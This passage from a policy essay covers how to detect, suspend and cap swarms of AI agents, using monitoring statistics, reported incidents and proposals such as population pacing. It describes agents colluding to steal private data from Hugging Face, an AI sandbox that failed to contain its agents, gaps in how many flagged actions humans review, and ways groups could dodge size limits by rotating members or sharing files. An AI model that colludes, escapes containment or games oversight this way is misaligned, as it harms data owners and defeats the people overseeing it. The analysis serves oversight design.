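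The exclusion also covers AI research and development, which may matter more than money. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26 percent of this work at the company, meaning that Claude completes most of a task while a person supervises. Agents that do this work could influence the next model, and the trigger would not count that influence as long as Anthropic had approved the work.

Outsiders would have to rely heavily on Anthropic's monitoring. An automated monitor checks every action on the platform before the agent carries it out. In August, it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000. A second system checks the agents' activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people see about 50 of those. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* says the monitoring should also catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents.

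If the system chose those 50 transcripts at random, and a group of 700 agents had one flagged transcript each, there would be only about a 30 percent chance that a person saw any of the group's transcripts in a given week. Anthropic sends people the highest-priority cases, so the real chance depends on how well the system ranks cases. The press reports don't estimate how much the monitors miss.

Even a few missed actions could add up in a deployment this large. Suppose every blocked decision was an attempt to take something, and the monitor missed one attempt for every ten it blocked. The agents would have succeeded about 2,100 times in August. At $50 each time, they would have taken about $105,000, though the attempts might be unrelated. When instances are linked only by working for the same company, reaching the group limit should therefore lead to an inquiry first. A suspension or halt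 should require evidence that the instances took the money together or could use it together.

An outside inquiry could be slow. METR recently studied how fast Anthropic is improving its models, using internal data that the company provided over about 11 weeks. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish. This suggests that inspectors should have access before the trigger fires, although METR was studying the pace of research, not investigating an incident. Anthropic has promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and they could check approvals as the company grants them.

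### Proof that arrives too late

A group of agents may achieve its goal before anyone can prove that the group exists. At Hugging Face, the first theft of private data came less than three days after the message board opened. The independent account appeared on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack ended. War on the Rocks' *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI* describes this as a general problem, because AI systems can coordinate at machine speed while human institutions investigate afterwards. The danger may also grow quickly. Amodei warned in September that a more capable version of the same swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*.

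Even a short reporting deadline can be too long. Under a draft bill from Anthropic, an independent evaluator would have 72 hours to report a serious risk to the Commerce Department. The department would then present the evidence to a federal judge, who would decide whether to halt the model's release. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, so the threshold depends on the amount of harm, not the number of agents. Hugging Face locked out its attackers within 72 hours of the first private data leaving its servers. An order against release would also not have affected the research model, because OpenAI never meant to release it.

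The bill's division of roles would still suit a decision to halt training, because neither the evaluator nor the department can impose the halt alone. A suspension has to come before any hearing, and it can rest on weaker evidence because a mistaken suspension costs much less than a mistaken training halt. If suspending a group for three days costs $1 million and would prevent $50 million in damage from a hostile group, suspension is worthwhile when the chance that the group is hostile exceeds 2 percent. If a training halt costs $5 billion and would prevent $10 billion in damage, the chance has to exceed 50 percent.

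At Hugging Face, the growth test might have worked in time. More than 50 agents joined the board within hours on 8 July, and at least 533 had joined before the attack. Someone counting members could have suspended the group on the evening of 9 July, about a day and a half before the first private data left. A three-day test would have been too late, so the trigger uses three days only for a halt.

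Agents can be suspended only after the people or software monitoring them recognise a problem. OpenAI's staff saw several signs of trouble but didn't realise what they meant. Even if they had, a group that needed only an hour would probably have succeeded. Wrongly suspending agents that run a hospital's schedules could also be far more expensive than this example assumes, so critical services would need a backup before relying on agents that someone else could suspend.

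### Raising group sizes gradually

Crawley and Tanaka propose two measures that would work before a group does anything wrong. Under *population pacing*, a developer gradually increases the number of agents in a controlled environment and tracks how their hacking ability changes with each increase. Red teaming ordinarily means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, but *ecological red teaming* tests whether a population could grow. Testers would measure how often groups of each size succeed in adding members, how many members each success adds, and how quickly defenders remove them.

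Existing tests of multi-agent systems usually keep the number of agents fixed. Crawley and Tanaka cite a Microsoft Research study of a network of more than 100 agents, compared with 70 in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, but neither tested whether the agents could add members. Crawley and Tanaka want developers to estimate the critical population for each new generation of models, keep deployments below it, and make the results available for oversight. They see this as a second way to slow down safely, alongside Amodei's plan to slow improvements in the models themselves.

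A developer might start with 16 agents and quadruple the number each time, to 64, 256, 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384. In Crawley and Tanaka's worked example, the critical population is about 463, so a group of 256 would shrink and a group of 1,024 would grow. The developer would discover this growth by running 1,024 agents, so the test environment would have to contain a population that could grow. Containment might fail, since OpenAI's sandbox was also supposed to be sealed and wasn't.

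The step before that, at 256 agents, would give little warning. A joint attempt in the example succeeds about 18 percent of the time, just below the break-even rate of 20 percent. If testers saw 18 successes in 100 attempts, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 11 to 27 percent, so a cautious developer would leave a margin, perhaps by deploying no more than a quarter of the largest number of agents that had passed the test.

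Pacing would also delay useful work. If each of the five increases took two weeks, reaching 16,384 agents would take ten weeks, and Anthropic would need a sixth increase to cover its 30,000. A developer that released a new model every two months would release each one before finishing the schedule for the last. It could shorten the schedule for a model that differed little from the previous one, but someone would have to decide how small the difference must be.

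Separate limits for each developer have a weakness similar to splitting. Suppose the critical population is 463 and three developers each run 300 agents. Each developer is below the threshold, but if all 900 agents cooperated, they might exceed it. Crawley and Tanaka assume in their model that the mix of models and tools stays the same as the population grows, so testing each developer's agents alone wouldn't show what the mixture could do. Developers would have to test their agents together or keep them apart.

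Naam's review of the available data in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* gives a reason to expect less danger from large groups. He concludes that more agents mainly solve problems faster, and that their gains on harder problems often diminish very quickly and may stop altogether. If hacking follows the same pattern, the critical population could be far larger than any real group, or might not exist.

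Naam acknowledges that the data are limited, and his main concern is whether AI systems can make research breakthroughs, which are harder to divide among agents than trying a thousand stolen passwords. Faster work can also help a group outgrow its losses. If larger groups perform better, agents may even have a reason to seek more members or resources, a concern Zarov and colleagues raise about their own training method. Naam's evidence is therefore a reason to start pacing at larger sizes, but not to skip the tests.

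In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) wants a much stricter limit. He argues that governments should outlaw large swarms because people can supervise only a small group of agents, "perhaps fewer than ten." Anthropic would have to divide its 30,000 agents into 3,334 groups of at most nine and find people to supervise each group. Even the eighteen instances that worked on one home network would exceed the limit.

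A limit on the number of agents is easy to enforce inside one system. Zarov and colleagues' software blocks the chief executive agent from hiring more specialists than its budget allows. But their limit applies only to how many specialists it has at once, so a chief executive limited to eight could still use 40 during a job by firing some and hiring others. A legal limit could also fail if several small groups passed notes to each other through a shared file, since each would stay below the limit while they worked as one large group.

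Other rules for swarms concern what the agents do. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) includes an exercise in drafting such rules for swarms that write software, run laboratory research, serve an online retailer's customers or manage deliveries. The exercise's instructions suggest rules on which agents may join, how they must treat each other, what penalties they face and when they may act in the real world. Rules on real-world action could be stricter for nine agents that can move money than for 10,000 that can only work on a mathematical proof.
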